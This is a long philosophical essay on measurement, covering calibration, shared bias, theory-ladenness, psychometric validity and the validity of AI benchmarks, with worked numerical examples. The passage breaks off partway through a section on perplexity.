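In the model-based account, a range of values is reasonable, rather than merely hoped for, when it coheres with background theory and when the outcomes of different instruments, environments and models cohere with each other.

Calibration needs both agreement among instruments and coherence with theory. Three infrared thermometers pointed at a patient's forehead may agree perfectly, but if a doctor wants the temperature inside the body, only physiology can show that they all measured the wrong thing. Comparisons are still needed because they can reveal errors that theory misses, such as those caused by a burr that a machinist with an excellent theory of steel has overlooked.

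Tal's test for atomic clocks applies to any set of sufficiently diverse methods: their results should agree within their uncertainties, and the uncertainties should come from appropriate models. Suppose the micrometer's uncertainty is 0.003 mm. Its result differs from the caliper's by 0.008 mm, which is within the uncertainty of the difference, √(0.010² + 0.003²), or about 0.0104 mm, so they pass. Now suppose an optical instrument, also with an uncertainty of 0.003 mm, gives 30.045 mm. Its result differs from the caliper's by more than four times the uncertainty of that difference, and from the micrometer's by almost nine times. Perhaps the optical instrument picked up the burr and the jaws of the other two missed it.

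The condition about models rules out agreement achieved just by inflating an uncertainty. The machinist could make all three instruments agree by giving the optical one an uncertainty of 0.05 mm, but the agreement would be worthless unless her model of that instrument justified the figure.

In a passage that Venner quotes, Tal holds that calibration evaluates accuracy through "coherence among models" and not through correlations between instruments' indications. If two calipers always show the same number, that correlation is evidence about a rod only when someone has a model of why both should respond to length.

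Venner, who reads Tal's work with an interest in chemical measurement, thinks that coherence is important but may not be a complete account. Venner argues that the phrase "gauge blocks of known length" leaves out the knowledge needed to make such blocks. Biologists, too, work hard to create standards, such as lines of genetically identical cells. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, because someone who grinds a block flat and sends it out has changed the world so that measurements will agree more easily, as well as modelling it. But the maker also has to check the block, so it isn't clear that making things gives us a way to know lengths without models.

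### When the instruments agree and are all wrong

Metrologists tell a story about a retired sea captain in Zanzibar who fired a gun every day at noon. He set his clock by the one in a watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker set that clock by the gun. The two clocks agreed, but their agreement was no evidence that either showed the correct time.

Comparing two instruments, such as the thermometers that read 50 and 44, reveals only the difference between their errors. An error they share cancels out, so the comparison would look the same whether that error was zero or enormous. This is a worry for any account that relies on agreement, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why convergence among inaccurate measurements should count as a sign of truth.

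In 1941 Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 km/s, give or take 4 km/s. Several experiments since the late 1920s had given similar results, but the value physicists accept today is about 16 km/s higher, a difference of four times the uncertainty Birge stated.

The usual reply is that the methods have to be different enough. A bias caused by bending jaws will not affect an instrument with no jaws. In the late 1940s Louis Essen and A. C. Gordon-Smith measured the speed of light from the resonance of microwaves in a metal cylinder and got about 299,792 km/s. Most earlier experimenters had timed beams of light over a measured path, several of them with the same kind of electrical shutter. A hundred calipers that trace back to one faulty block provide only one piece of evidence about that block's length, which is why Tal's condition requires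 "sufficiently diverse" methods. The models help to judge diversity because they show which assumptions two methods share.

This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because different methods may still share assumptions that no one has noticed. Before Essen's work, a physicist could have argued in good faith that the methods were diverse enough, since at least one of the earlier experiments had used a rotating mirror instead of an electrical shutter.

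A defender of the uncertainty-based conception can add that Birge never claimed to know the true value. He gave a range that seemed reasonable on the evidence of 1941, and later evidence showed that it was too narrow. Birge was therefore not unreasonable, but anyone who relied on his figure was still wrong by 16 km/s. People want reasonable ranges because they expect them to contain the right answer most of the time, and an account without this expectation would leave it unclear why anyone should calibrate.

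The remaining possibility is a bias that every possible method shares and no theory could reveal. Such a bias would be no reason to distrust calipers in particular. Whether it would be a hidden error or no error at all depends on one's view of realism, an issue that belongs with the question of whether measurement can test the theories it relies on.

### Does the rod have an exact length?

Both sides of the argument about bias have so far assumed that there is a true value. The philosopher Paul Teller disputes this in *Measurement Accuracy Realism*. He argues that phrases such as "the temperature of the water in this glass" don't pick out any one exact quantity, though he says expressly that he is not denying that exact quantities exist in nature. This claim is narrower and, I think, easier to defend than the one the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him, which is that the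 quantities physicists usually measure don't have definite values.

One of his examples is the speed of sound in the Sydney Opera House at 8 pm on 1 January 2013. This description does not specify whether the building includes the vestibule, whether the doors are open, or whether there is an audience. Sound also travels faster in warm air, and the temperature varies within the building. Even with these details settled, the description will still leave something open, so there is no single number for a measurement to be close to.

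Teller finds the same problem in units and in quantities in general. No real caesium atom can match the one in the definition of the second, and he sees no unique way to translate the ideal case into a real duration. "Mass" means different things in Newton's theory, relativity and quantum field theory, and a later theory may change its meaning again.

The phrase might pick out a range of values instead of a point, but Teller asks what would fix the ends of the range. One could take every exact temperature and pressure that fits the description of the air, and collect the resulting speeds. But each of these values would have to be an average over some distance, and the description doesn't specify the distance. He thinks the problem is worse for units, since nobody has a list of all the ways a better theory might correct an idealised definition.

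He would keep talk of true values but have people treat it as an idealisation, like a frictionless plane. When measurements satisfy Tal's test, every available method gives the same answer within the stated uncertainties, so proceeding as if there were one exact value does no harm. The "error" is then the measured value's distance from the value the quantity would have in the simplified world that our theories describe.

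Much of this is hard to deny for something like the length of a rod. The ends of the rod are not perfectly flat, so its length to the nearest nanometre depends on which points one chooses. But a large error is still an error, even if the quantity is vague at a fine scale. In another of Teller's examples, John turns off his car at 4:59:32, steps through his front door at 5:00:02 and hangs up his hat at 5:00:05. There is no exact moment when he arrived home, but it is accurate to say that he got home at five and wrong to say six, whichever moment one picks. Likewise, a caliper that shows 30.04 for the machinist's rod reads too high on any sensible way of making "the length of the rod" more exact. Realists can keep their idea of error for mistakes of that size. Teller's own definition of "accurate enough" allows for this, since it requires a result to be close enough, for present purposes, to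 almost any of the values that would serve.

His argument matters more when instruments become as precise as the definitions of what they measure. For example, the definition of the second did not state the temperature of the caesium atom, and this omission began to matter once clocks were precise enough.

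## If measurement depends on theory, can it still test theory?

A machinist needs a theory of how metals expand to turn a caliper reading into a length, and physicists need general relativity to correct a caesium clock. Philosophers call this dependence "theory-ladenness". But scientists also use measurements to test their theories, and if the model of an instrument assumes a hypothesis, readings from that instrument seem unable to count against the hypothesis.

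### Testing expansion with something that expands

Franklin (2015), in *The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment*, discusses using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand as they get hotter. The thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, which is an instance of the hypothesis under test.

How bad this is depends on the object. If she tests whether the mercury expands evenly, the test is empty, because the evenly spaced marks on the scale already assume that it does. She can still test whether an iron bar expands, because nothing in the thermometer forces the bar to grow when the mercury does. Water shrinks between 0 and 4 °C while the mercury rises, so even this thermometer can produce evidence against the claim that everything expands when heated. But the thermometer alone can't refute a stubborn defender of the claim who says that the water was really cooling and that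 mercury expands as it cools.

Franklin's solution is to calibrate the mercury thermometer against one that works differently, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer. The gas in it can't expand, so the experimenter reads its pressure, which is nearly proportional to absolute temperature. If the pressure is 100 kPa in melting ice, it will be about 118.3 kPa at 50 °C. The experimenter puts both instruments in a bath, waits until the gas pressure reaches 118.3 kPa, and marks the mercury's level as "50", without assuming anything about how mercury expands.

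The gas thermometer doesn't avoid the circularity completely, because the glass bulb around the gas expands too. But between 0 and 100 °C an ordinary glass bulb expands by only about a quarter of one percent, while the pressure of the gas rises by 37%, so a mistaken belief about glass would have little effect on the measurement. The gas thermometer also relies on a theory of gases, which someone might want to test with other instruments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists can usually avoid circularity in this way when they test a single hypothesis. Avoiding it is harder when they are testing a whole theory and all the available instruments depend on that theory.

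### Chemists who corrected their data to fit the law

The historian Thomas Kuhn describes such a case from chemistry in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Most eighteenth-century chemists counted salt water as a compound because they thought the same forces of attraction held salt water and copper oxide together. The amount of salt dissolved in water can vary, so it seemed obvious that compounds need not have fixed proportions. When Joseph Proust claimed that all compounds have fixed proportions, Claude Berthollet produced counterexamples, which Proust called mixtures. Both had impressive experiments, but neither could convince the other.

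John Dalton assumed that atoms combine in simple ratios, such as one to one, and that any process in which substances combined in variable proportions was not purely chemical. These assumptions made fixed proportions true by definition, but they also had a consequence that chemists could check. If two elements form two compounds, the amounts of one element that combine with a fixed amount of the other should be in a simple ratio. Chemists had recorded 56% oxygen in one oxide of carbon and 72% in the other. That is 56/44 = 1.27 grams and 72/28 = 2.57 grams of oxygen per gram of carbon, a ratio of almost exactly 1 to 2.

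Other results didn't fit Dalton's theory. Proust was a fine experimenter, but his measurements of the two oxides of copper gave a ratio of 1.47 to 1, where the theory required 2 to 1. Chemists accepted the theory anyway, and spent almost another generation improving their techniques until the numbers agreed with it. In a 1961 paper, Kuhn wrote that physical science has its own "self-fulfilling prophesies".

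Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, takes this remark seriously. A bank is sound partly because its depositors believe it is, and Bloor argues that scientists similarly create their own standard of "reasonable agreement" between theory and experiment by treating certain results as close enough. Kuhn noted that spectroscopists expected six or eight matching digits, while theorists of stellar magnitudes might accept an answer wrong by a factor of ten. Bloor's comparison works for the standard of agreement but not for the copper example, because belief doesn't change how much oxygen an oxide contains.

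The copper example also shows how a correction guided by a theory can be fair. Suppose, for illustration, that 36% of the copper in Proust's sample of the lower oxide actually belonged to the higher one. The sample would then contain 1.36 times as much oxygen as the pure lower oxide for the same amount of copper, and a true ratio of 2 would appear as 2/1.36 = 1.47. Dalton's theory gives a chemist a reason to suspect the sample, but it has no effect on whether the ratio rises when she purifies it, or whether it rises past 2 to 2.3.

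The danger is that she will stop looking for impurities as soon as she gets the answer she expects. Particle physicists now often guard against this with blind analysis, settling the corrections before they see the result.

Kuhn still thought measurement had value as evidence. In his view, it was ordinarily used to apply an accepted theory more widely and precisely, and this work sometimes exposed a discrepancy that no correction could remove. Even then, he thought, measurements counted against a theory only in comparison with a rival that explained the discrepancy. Around 1900, physicists measured the radiation from hot bodies and described their results in terms of classical physics. The results contradicted Wien's law, the accepted formula for that radiation, and led Max Planck to introduce the quantum.

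### Can rivals agree on what they have measured?

Kuhn also claimed, more radically, that rival theories may give the same words different meanings, so their supporters can't simply compare predictions. For example, "mass" is constant in Newton's mechanics, but in one common presentation of relativity it increases with speed.

Franklin replies with an experiment that can be described without the word "mass". An experimenter puts a compressed spring between two balls, releases it, and keeps the pair if they fly apart at equal speeds. The experimenter then fires one ball at the other, which is at rest, so that they collide without losing energy, and measures the angle between their paths after the collision. Newton's theory predicts exactly 90°, and relativity predicts less. In a symmetrical collision at nine tenths of the speed of light, the relativistic angle would be about 76°. Physicists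 have collided protons in this way and found an angle of less than 90°.

The experiment still needs theory, such as the geometry used to measure the angle. But both sides accept that theory, which is enough for a fair test between them.

Theory can do more damage when it determines which experiments people do. In 1928, Richard Cox and his colleagues scattered electrons twice from heavy atoms and found an unexpected difference between left and right. Soon afterwards, Neville Mott predicted a different asymmetry, of about 10%, between forward and backward scattering. Experimenters spent the 1930s looking for Mott's effect. Apart from one fraudulent series of results, they failed to find it until the early 1940s, when someone discovered a fault in the experiments. So experiments designed around a theory could contradict it for a decade. But only a student of Cox's followed up the left-right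 result, which in hindsight was evidence that nature distinguishes left from right in certain radioactive decays, as physicists established in 1957.

### Why theory is needed at all

Most philosophers of measurement now think that a reading with no theory behind it would not be evidence for anything, a view Pierre Duhem had already argued for in 1906. The older debate assumed that theory contaminates observation, and that pure observation would be better evidence.

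In 1941 Andrew McKellar worked out from starlight that molecules in interstellar space had a temperature of about 2.3 degrees above absolute zero, but few people saw any significance in the figure. After the 1965 discovery of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, physicists recognised that McKellar had already measured it. In *How Evidence Is Made*, Lazutkina (2026) uses the history of this radiation to ask how an empirical result comes to bear on a theory, and argues that no single recent account fully answers the question.

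Theory also makes instruments more accurate. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, quote Duhem's explanation that a physicist has two instruments in mind, the real one and a simplified one made of theoretical symbols. Correcting a result means replacing the simplified instrument with one more like the real one.

Kuhn's own example was a pendulum, which one can use to measure the strength of gravity, g. For an ideal pendulum of length L and period T,

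g = 4π²L/T²

Suppose a brass ball of radius 3 cm hangs with its centre 1 m below the pivot, swings 10° to each side, and has a measured period of 2.01046 seconds. The value of g calculated from this period changes as the model of the pendulum becomes more realistic.

| What the model now includes | g, in m/s² |
|---|---|
| A point on a weightless string, making tiny swings | 9.767 |
| The actual size of the swings | 9.804 |
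| The size of the ball | 9.808 |
| The buoyancy of the air | 9.809 |
| The air that the ball drags along with it | 9.810 |

All these corrections rely on Newton's mechanics, but they can still fail a test. If the second row is right, swinging the ball through only 5° should shorten the period, and the simplest model should then give 9.795 instead of 9.767. If it didn't, something would be wrong with the theory or the apparatus.

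Not every result depends on the details of the theory behind an instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Experiment in Physics* describes Ian Hacking's example of the microscope. Ernst Abbe showed that diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes small objects, is important to how microscopes work. This changed the theory of the instrument considerably, but people went on trusting the images, in part because they could manipulate a cell and watch what happened.

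*The Terminal Obsession*, a draft chapter from 2025, argues that theory-ladenness is a problem only for empiricists who insist on a strict division between what comes from experience and what does not. That removes the general objection to using theory, but an experimenter with only a mercury thermometer would still need another way to check how mercury expands.

### Measuring where there was no thermometer

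If measurements can rely heavily on theory, it is unclear how much observation they need. Tal calls this the "problem of observational grounding". It matters because calling a procedure a measurement suggests that its results can serve as scientific evidence.

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued in 2009 that some computer simulations count as measurements, including some that track how systems of many interacting bodies evolve. She points out that physicists defend the accuracy of a laboratory measurement by appealing to their models of the object and the apparatus, not directly to the materials. She concludes that a simulation's output deserves the same status as a laboratory measurement if the models are good and the program implements them well.

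Wendy Parker, another philosopher of science, makes a more limited claim about weather. Meteorologists estimate past temperatures in places that had no thermometer through data assimilation, which combines a computer forecast with readings from nearby. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model forecasts 12 °C at a harbour and 14 °C at a point out at sea, each with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A thermometer at the harbour then reads 10 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The forecast was 2 degrees too high there, so it was probably too high at sea as well. If the forecast errors at the two places have a correlation of 0.8, the correction at sea should be a fraction

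(0.8 × 2 × 2)/(2² + 1²) = 0.64

of the 2-degree difference. The estimate for the sea is therefore 14 − 1.28, or about 12.7 °C, and its standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.4 °C.

Parker thinks that the whole procedure, including the thermometers as well as the computing, can belong on a spectrum with ordinary measurement. These authors, together with Marcel Boumans, who has argued that some economic models are measuring instruments, suggest several conditions:

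- The result is empirically grounded, so it depends on data from the world.
- It looks backward, to a state that the system was actually in, and does not forecast a later one.
- The models are well constructed, and people understand their limitations and uncertainties.
- The relation between inputs and outputs is stable, and people can check it against known facts (Boumans's condition).

The first condition separates the two cases. If the harbour thermometer had read 14 °C, the same model would have given an estimate of 15.3 °C for the sea. A simulation that takes in no data about a particular system would give the same output whatever that system was doing. It can show what a theory implies, which is often hard to work out, but it can't show that the theory is false. Morrison is right that models justify claims about accuracy, but models still can't replace data.

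Estimates can also depend on readings to different degrees. If the harbour were so far away that the correlation was only 0.1, the fraction would fall to 0.08 and the estimate would be 13.8 °C, almost the original forecast. Climate scientists use reconstructed temperatures to evaluate climate models. Where readings are sparse and the reconstruction model shares assumptions with the climate model, the two could agree simply because they make the same mistake, so the original worry about circularity applies again. Parker advises paying less attention to whether a number came from an instrument or a computer and more to how uncertain it is and why.

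### Do the results describe the world?

Some philosophers conclude from this that measurement outcomes don't describe quantities that exist independently of us. People correct instruments until they agree with one another and with the theory, so the agreement is partly a result of those corrections. Checking whether the agreed values also match reality would require comparing them with the quantity itself, without using any measurement or theory, which Bas van Fraassen calls an "impossible god-like view". The choices that shaped the standards, such as those in Chang's history of temperature, also depended on what people wanted and already believed. With a different history, scientists might have reached other, equally coherent results. Tal adds that it is a "conceptual mistake" to think one can divide the stability of standard time into a part due to people and a part due to nature.

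Isaac accepts nearly all of this as a description of how people measure, but still defends realism. One reason is that different methods agree, as did the two described earlier for Avogadro's constant. Physicists also obtained the constant from the blue of the sky and the glow of hot bodies. If each number were mainly a product of the theory behind it, the agreement would be a remarkable coincidence.

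His other reason is precision. When biologists find that birds descend from dinosaurs, they can consistently choose either to count birds as dinosaurs or not to. Numbers leave less room for such choices. The difference between 100 and 102 doesn't depend on any thermometer, so if water seems to boil at 100 in one vessel and 102 in another, experimenters can't remove the discrepancy by redefining "two". They can look for conditions that give steadier results, but they will find them only if the world is stable enough. In early measurements of Avogadro's constant, a single method typically gave two or three significant figures, and different methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude. By 2014 physicists were measuring it to nine or more significant figures.

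Isaac concludes that successful measurement reveals "fixed points", such as the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen, and the pattern of distances between them. He expects these to survive even if theories of heat change completely.

However, the argument from precision doesn't establish the distances between temperatures. As with Regnault's air thermometers, the results would be just as repeatable if every instrument were re-marked by the same uneven rule. If everyone squared each Celsius reading and divided by 100, ice would still melt at 0 and water would still boil at 100, but naphthalene's melting point would move from about 80 to 64. Repeatability therefore supports the existence and order of the three points, but choosing 80 over 64 requires a theory such as Thomson's, or a preference for simpler laws.

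Avogadro's constant leaves no such freedom to adjust the scale, because it is a count of the particles in a given amount of substance. A coherentist can still object that every method of measuring it assumes that particles exist, but has no good explanation of why such different methods give the same number.

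## How do researchers show that a test measures what it is meant to measure?

Physicists trust the modern value of Avogadro's constant partly because very different methods give the same number. A psychologist who wants to measure depression has fewer such methods to compare. Her main instrument is a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, on which patients rate how often nine problems have bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals range from 0 to 27, and doctors commonly evaluate patients further if they score 10 or above.

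Suppose a cancer patient on chemotherapy sleeps badly, feels tired, has no appetite and can't concentrate nearly every day, but isn't sad. He scores 12 on a depression test, and next week he will probably score 12 again. Psychologists call this kind of consistency reliability. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users mean it to measure. This test is meant to measure depression, which is a construct, an abstract attribute that nobody can observe directly. The patient's score is reliable, but it probably reflects his chemotherapy rather than depression.

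Psychometricians usually write a score as X = T + E, where E is random error and T is called the "true score". Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from T. If scores in a clinic have a variance of 25 and random error accounts for 5 of it, the reliability is 20/25 = 0.8. Doubling the number of similar questions doubles T, which quadruples its variance to 80, but the error variance only doubles, to 10. The reliability is then 80/90, or about 0.89.

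The name "true score" is misleading because T, the average a person would get over many imagined repetitions, includes any systematic error, such as the living-room thermometer's extra 0.3 degrees. A reliable test can therefore still measure the wrong thing. For example, twenty variations on "I feel tired" would measure tiredness very reliably but would be a poor test of depression.

### What a well-fitting model leaves open

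The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a more informative model of test scores in 1960. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = exp(θ − b)/(1 + exp(θ − b))

If Anna's ability is 1 and a question's difficulty is 0, her probability of answering correctly is 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73. On a question of difficulty 2, her probability is about 0.27. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is exactly one half.

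The model's main attraction is that it separates people's abilities from the difficulty of the questions. The odds that a person of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b are exp(θ − b). If Anna's ability is 1 and Ben's is 0, her odds are exp(1), or about 2.72, times his on every question, however hard. Researchers can compare two people who answered different questions if they have put all the questions on one scale.

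Researchers can also check how well the model fits the data. Suppose a mathematics test mixes plain sums with long word problems, and some pupils read poorly. Those pupils will find the word problems much harder than the sums, while good readers may find the two equally hard. A model that gives each question the same difficulty for all pupils will therefore fit badly.

Now suppose that every question is equally wordy. Poor readers lose marks evenly across the test, and the model may fit very well. But θ then blends arithmetic and reading ability, and nothing in the equation distinguishes that blend from arithmetic ability alone. A good fit is evidence that one number per person is enough to predict the answers. (Whether that number reflects a quantity is a separate question, on which Michell disagreed with Borsboom and Mellenbergh.) To find out what the number represents, researchers need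 evidence from outside the test.

### Networks and matrices

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to validate a test. They thought that a construct, such as depression, gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. If the PHQ-9 measures depression, scores should be higher among people in treatment for depression than among their neighbours, should fall after effective therapy, and should predict time off work. Researchers test these expectations one by one. When one fails, the questionnaire, the theory of depression or the study may be wrong, so researchers have to judge all three together, much as Tal thinks scientists judge whether two instruments measure the same quantity.

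Physics has networks of claims tight enough to define a concept by its role in them. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, observe that social scientists and doctors generally can't define concepts this way, in part because they lack mathematical theories. Their networks are loose, so many constructs can fit the same place. For example, a questionnaire about general misery would also separate patients from neighbours and predict time off work.

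In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter check, in which researchers measure several traits with several methods and compare all the correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no linear relation. Here are invented results for depression and anxiety, each measured with a questionnaire and with a clinician's interview.

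| | Depression, questionnaire | Anxiety, questionnaire | Depression, interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | 0.70 | | |
| Depression, interview | 0.50 | 0.35 | |
| Anxiety, interview | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The two measures of depression correlate at 0.50 and the two of anxiety at 0.48. Both correlations are higher than the 0.35 and 0.33 between different traits measured by different methods, so the scores carry some information specific to each trait. But the two questionnaires correlate at 0.70, although they are about different traits. Some people tend to tick high numbers whatever the question, which can raise this correlation. If the effects of trait and method simply add, about half of the 0.70 comes from the shared method. A researcher who had used only questionnaires would have attributed all of it to a relationship between depression and anxiety.

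The methods in the matrix must differ in their errors. If the clinicians read the questionnaires before their interviews, a correlation of 0.50 would be much weaker evidence of validity.

### Is validity a property of the test or of the argument?

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. Validating an interpretation or use means making the case for each step from the scores to the conclusion or decision. The PHQ-9 might be good enough to decide which patients a doctor should talk to for longer but not who gets disability benefits, because people who know that money depends on a high score have a reason to exaggerate. Messick also wanted researchers to consider the social consequences of using a test. Some critics think this confuses whether a test works with whether people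 should use it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the argument-based procedure in four steps:

- State the conclusion someone wants to draw from the scores.
- List the conditions under which that conclusion would follow.
- Gather evidence for and against each condition.
- Cut the conclusion back to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again.

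Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2004 that the theory of validity had become too complicated. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand. Correlations can't establish this kind of causal link. Tall people tend to be heavier, but a tape measure held against their height doesn't measure weight, even poorly, because their weight doesn't affect the reading. The three concluded that researchers should study how people arrive at their answers, whereas Cronbach and Meehl would have them look for more relations between test scores and other variables.

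This definition captures something that the network account misses, but it is lax because the attribute need not be the only cause of the scores. A questionnaire that responds slightly to depression and strongly to chemotherapy meets the definition, although Borsboom and his colleagues could reply that it is a valid test of low quality. The definition is also demanding, because it requires the attribute to exist. Borsboom later helped to develop the theory that depression is a set of symptoms that cause one another, and that no single condition causes them all. For example, sleeplessness causes tiredness, which makes it hard to concentrate. If that theory is right, there is no common cause for the PHQ-9 total to measure, but the total could still be useful for predicting who will need help.

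Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, because the causal account defines validity and the argument-based account describes how to establish it. This works when the attribute exists, but the accounts conflict when it may not, because someone can make a good case for using a score even if it measures nothing in Borsboom's sense.

Larroulet Philippi argues that any successful account of validity must name the research purpose, because different purposes require different properties from an instrument. Suppose that men consistently score 3 points lower on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, than equally depressed women. Comparing men's scores with women's would be misleading, but the questionnaire could still show whether a treatment helped a group of men, because the 3 points cancel when researchers subtract the scores before treatment from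 those after it.

### Concepts too varied for one scale

In 2016, Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron examined how researchers validate measures of well-being. They accept the logic of construct validation, which balances many kinds of evidence, but say that in practice researchers avoid theory. Researchers typically check whether the answers to a questionnaire correlate with one another and whether the total correlates with older questionnaires. They seldom consider whether being satisfied with one's life is the same as doing well. Someone who has learned to expect little may be quite satisfied without doing well. If the old questionnaires miss this, a new one that agrees with them will miss it too, and the agreement will still seem to show that the new one is valid.

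However, better theory might not produce a single scale. Bradburn and colleagues distinguish "pinpoint" concepts, such as age or the mortality rate, from what the philosopher Otto Neurath called *Ballungen*, a word for congested things such as cities with no clear edge. Health, poverty and disability are *Ballungen*. Often no feature is common to all cases of such a concept, and which features matter depends on the use.

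The psychiatric diagnosis of depression shows how loose such a concept can be. The American diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, so 227 different combinations qualify. Two patients can both be diagnosed with only one symptom in common. Bradburn and colleagues think such mixtures help explain why it is hard to model mental disorders, or to find treatments that work well for everyone in a category.

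They describe three ways to represent a congested concept. Researchers can pick out one precise feature and drop the rest. Geneticists and epidemiologists both do this with "race", but they pick different features. Researchers can also report a table of indicators, which keeps more of the meaning but often gives no overall ranking. Or they can combine the indicators into an index, but then the ranking may depend on the weights. Suppose hospital A scores 80 for survival and 50 for staffing, and hospital B scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, B is ahead by 67.5 to 65. If survival counts for 70%, A is ahead by 71 to 64.5. More data about the hospitals wouldn't settle which weights are right, because the weights express how much people care about survival and staffing.

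Economic inequality raises the same difficulty. One five-person society has incomes of 2, 9, 9, 9 and 21, and another has incomes of 5, 5, 5, 10 and 25. The richest person has 42% of the income in the first society and 50% in the second, so the second looks more unequal. But the poorest person has 4% in the first and 10% in the second, which makes the first look more unequal. Subramanian (2019), in *The Measurement of Economic Inequality*, argues that inequality measures can only be as convincing as the ethical axioms behind them.

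Alessandra Basso and Anna Alexandrova (2026), in *Measurement requires compromises*, sort the considerations that guide the design of a measure into four "drivers": epistemic, ethical, pragmatic and metrological. They find tensions among the four in the *World Inequality Report 2022*. Such tensions can arise when researchers try to compare countries on one standard, which is a metrological aim, because they have to estimate incomes even where tax records are poor, and those estimates will be less accurate. A measure that newspapers can explain in a sentence may also leave out the people who matter most under an ethical theory. Basso and Alexandrova conclude that researchers have to compromise case by case, because improving a measure in one respect often makes it worse in another.

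In a 2024 paper, Duque, Tal and Barbic argued that these choices should reflect the values of the people concerned. For a depression questionnaire, these people would presumably include patients, who may care more about getting back to work than about their appetite. Mark Fabian and Alexandrova had made a similar proposal in 2022. According to the Psychometric Society, Tal is developing guidelines for responsible measurement in clinical psychology.

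Miguel Ohnesorge replied in *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* (2025) that this compromise fails because it takes a basic premise for granted. Even if he is wrong, patients' agreement about which problems matter to them isn't evidence that their answers reflect a single attribute, or that a fall in score from 20 to 15 reflects as large a change as one from 10 to 5. Consulting patients can make a measure more relevant and its use more legitimate, but researchers still have to do the rest of the validation.

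### Do benchmarks measure what AI systems can do?

Computer scientists face these problems whenever they test an AI system. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule and usually a public ranking. The American defence research agency DARPA made benchmarks standard in the late 1980s, when officials needed a way to judge progress after researchers had promised far more than they delivered. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmarks to psychological tests, with models as the test takers.

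Researchers begin with the narrowest conclusion, that a model will do about as well on new questions of the same kind as it did on the test. This follows if nobody used the test questions to build the model, the questions are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a score of 81% from another model is weak evidence that the other model is better.

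People usually want to conclude more from a test score than how well a model did on that test. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that models have to sort into fixed classes. Anyone who treats higher ImageNet scores as progress in recognising images has to assume that the gains carry over to other collections, and that sorting photographs into these classes is a fair stand-in for image recognition in general. Random sampling supports neither assumption. Low scores raise a similar problem. In the Fragile Families Challenge, every model predicted young people's life outcomes poorly, and some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are unpredictable. To conclude that they are, researchers would first have to rule out that the sample was too small or that the data left out something important.

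Evidence suggests that many language-model benchmarks have undergone little validation. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues published a review in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half aimed to measure abilities with unclear or contested definitions, such as reasoning, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Bean and colleagues also noted that exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark built from such exams may overstate how well a model handles harder numbers.

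Hanna Wallach and colleagues propose borrowing a framework from the social sciences. Downes, a writer on education and technology, summarises its four levels as the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements themselves. For reasoning, the background concept would be everything people mean by the word. A systematised concept might be "solving problems that take at least four deductive steps", an instrument might be 500 puzzles with a marking scheme, and the measurements would be the marks that particular answers receive. Separating the levels helps people see which one they disagree about. Someone who says that the puzzles are too easy is criticising the instrument, while someone who says that reasoning also includes noticing a bad question is criticising the systematised concept.

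Even a well-made benchmark becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately. Near that limit, differences between models' scores may reflect the faulty questions more than the models' knowledge.

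METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids the ceiling by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 forum post, objects that the short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones tend to require expertise in programming and machine learning. The measure therefore mixes the ability to keep going with expertise, as the wordy mathematics test mixed arithmetic with reading. To separate them, METR would need long tasks that require little expertise and short tasks that require a lot.

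Another response is to combine many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of one such index, describes how the index uses item response theory, which includes the Rasch model, to put AI models and benchmarks on one scale even when each model has taken only some of the tests. As with the Rasch model, a good fit would show only that one number predicts most of the scores. Calling that number "capability" requires further argument.

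### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which doesn't rely on test questions. He also published OpenAI's own figures. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −ln(p), the same as for the sepsis model. The average penalty is the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the loss.

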